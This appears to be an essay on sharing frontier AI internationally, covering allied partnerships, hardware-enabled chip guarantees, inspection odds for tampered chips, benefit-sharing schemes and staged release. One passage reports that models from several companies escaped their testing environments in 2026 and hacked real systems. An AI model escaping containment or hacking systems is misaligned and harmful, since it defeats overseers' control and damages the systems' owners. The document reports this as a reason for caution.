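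*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied countries that would develop frontier models and share them among its members. Users in member states could access a model through a central API, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country to run locally.

The US government could cut off the central service overnight, as it showed in June. Taking back a local copy would be much harder, but the government could stop sending new ones, and the existing copy would then become outdated. Each extra copy could also be stolen, so the proposal requires protection against spies from hostile states.

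Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb, as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries. But the agreement also shows how such arrangements can fail, because it could not stop the US Congress from passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off.

Hardware might enforce a promise more reliably. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done and limit what it will do. Two rival blocs could each supply one of these processors, and the chip would lock if the processors gave conflicting results. States might use such chips to guarantee one another a share of computing power.

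Inspectors would have to catch chips tampered with in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random 1 in 1,000 in detail. The chance of catching at least one of n compromised chips is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for 1,000 compromised chips. But stealing a powerful model might take only one, which this stage would catch 0.1% of the time. The plan includes several other layers of inspection, but a holder with a superhuman advisor would be the opponent most likely to get past them. Guaranteed computing power would also be worth less each year if the holder kept its newest models to itself.

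Countries could share money or chips instead of access. According to GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sharing chips and other resources would help countries build their own AI but could spread dangerous technology and slow progress at the frontier. Sharing access may be easier to arrange, though it would still need rules against misuse. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from the University of Oxford, would distribute economic gains fairly, help poorer countries develop their own capacity, and limit the spread of dangerous abilities.

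The country that holds the best model needs a reason to agree to any of this. The 2025 proposal for an allied partnership notes that many international agreements are deals, such as treaties under which countries share the benefits of genetic resources in return for access to them. Countries without a frontier developer could make similar deals if they had something the developers needed, such as electricity, land for data centres or equipment for making chips. A poor country with none of these would have to rely on the moral argument.

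### The danger of opening too soon

Wider access gives more people a chance to misuse a model. The commentator Leicht calls security the most obvious reason outsiders will not get the best models promptly. CyberScoop reports that over the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their testing environments and in some cases hacked real systems. A strict deadline for releasing those models would have been reckless.

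A bad release could also harm people who never wanted access, and nobody could reverse a successful biological attack. But Forethought argues that leaving dangerous abilities with a single person or group creates a very high risk of a coup, which might also be irreversible. To avoid that, it would accept some risk of dangerous abilities spreading, though it would share the most dangerous ones only with trusted people under supervision.

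Forethought thinks it unlikely that sharing strategic advice widely would be catastrophic. That judgment is plausible, because an adversary's good plan matters less when everyone else can plan equally well. But nobody has tested it with a superhuman advisor, and such advice might help a terrorist group recruit and organise. Blocking requests about weapons would prevent only some of that help.

A developer that keeps the weights can widen access in steps and reverse a step if something goes wrong. It could start with courts, legislators of all parties and auditors, then admit universities and local authorities, and finally the public, with help on hacking and virology still blocked. At each step, the developer could see how people misuse the model before admitting more users. The danger is that the developer stops after the first step and cites caution indefinitely. An independent body could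 require it to justify each further delay with specific evidence of harm, and the legislators and judges who already had access could use the model to check that evidence.
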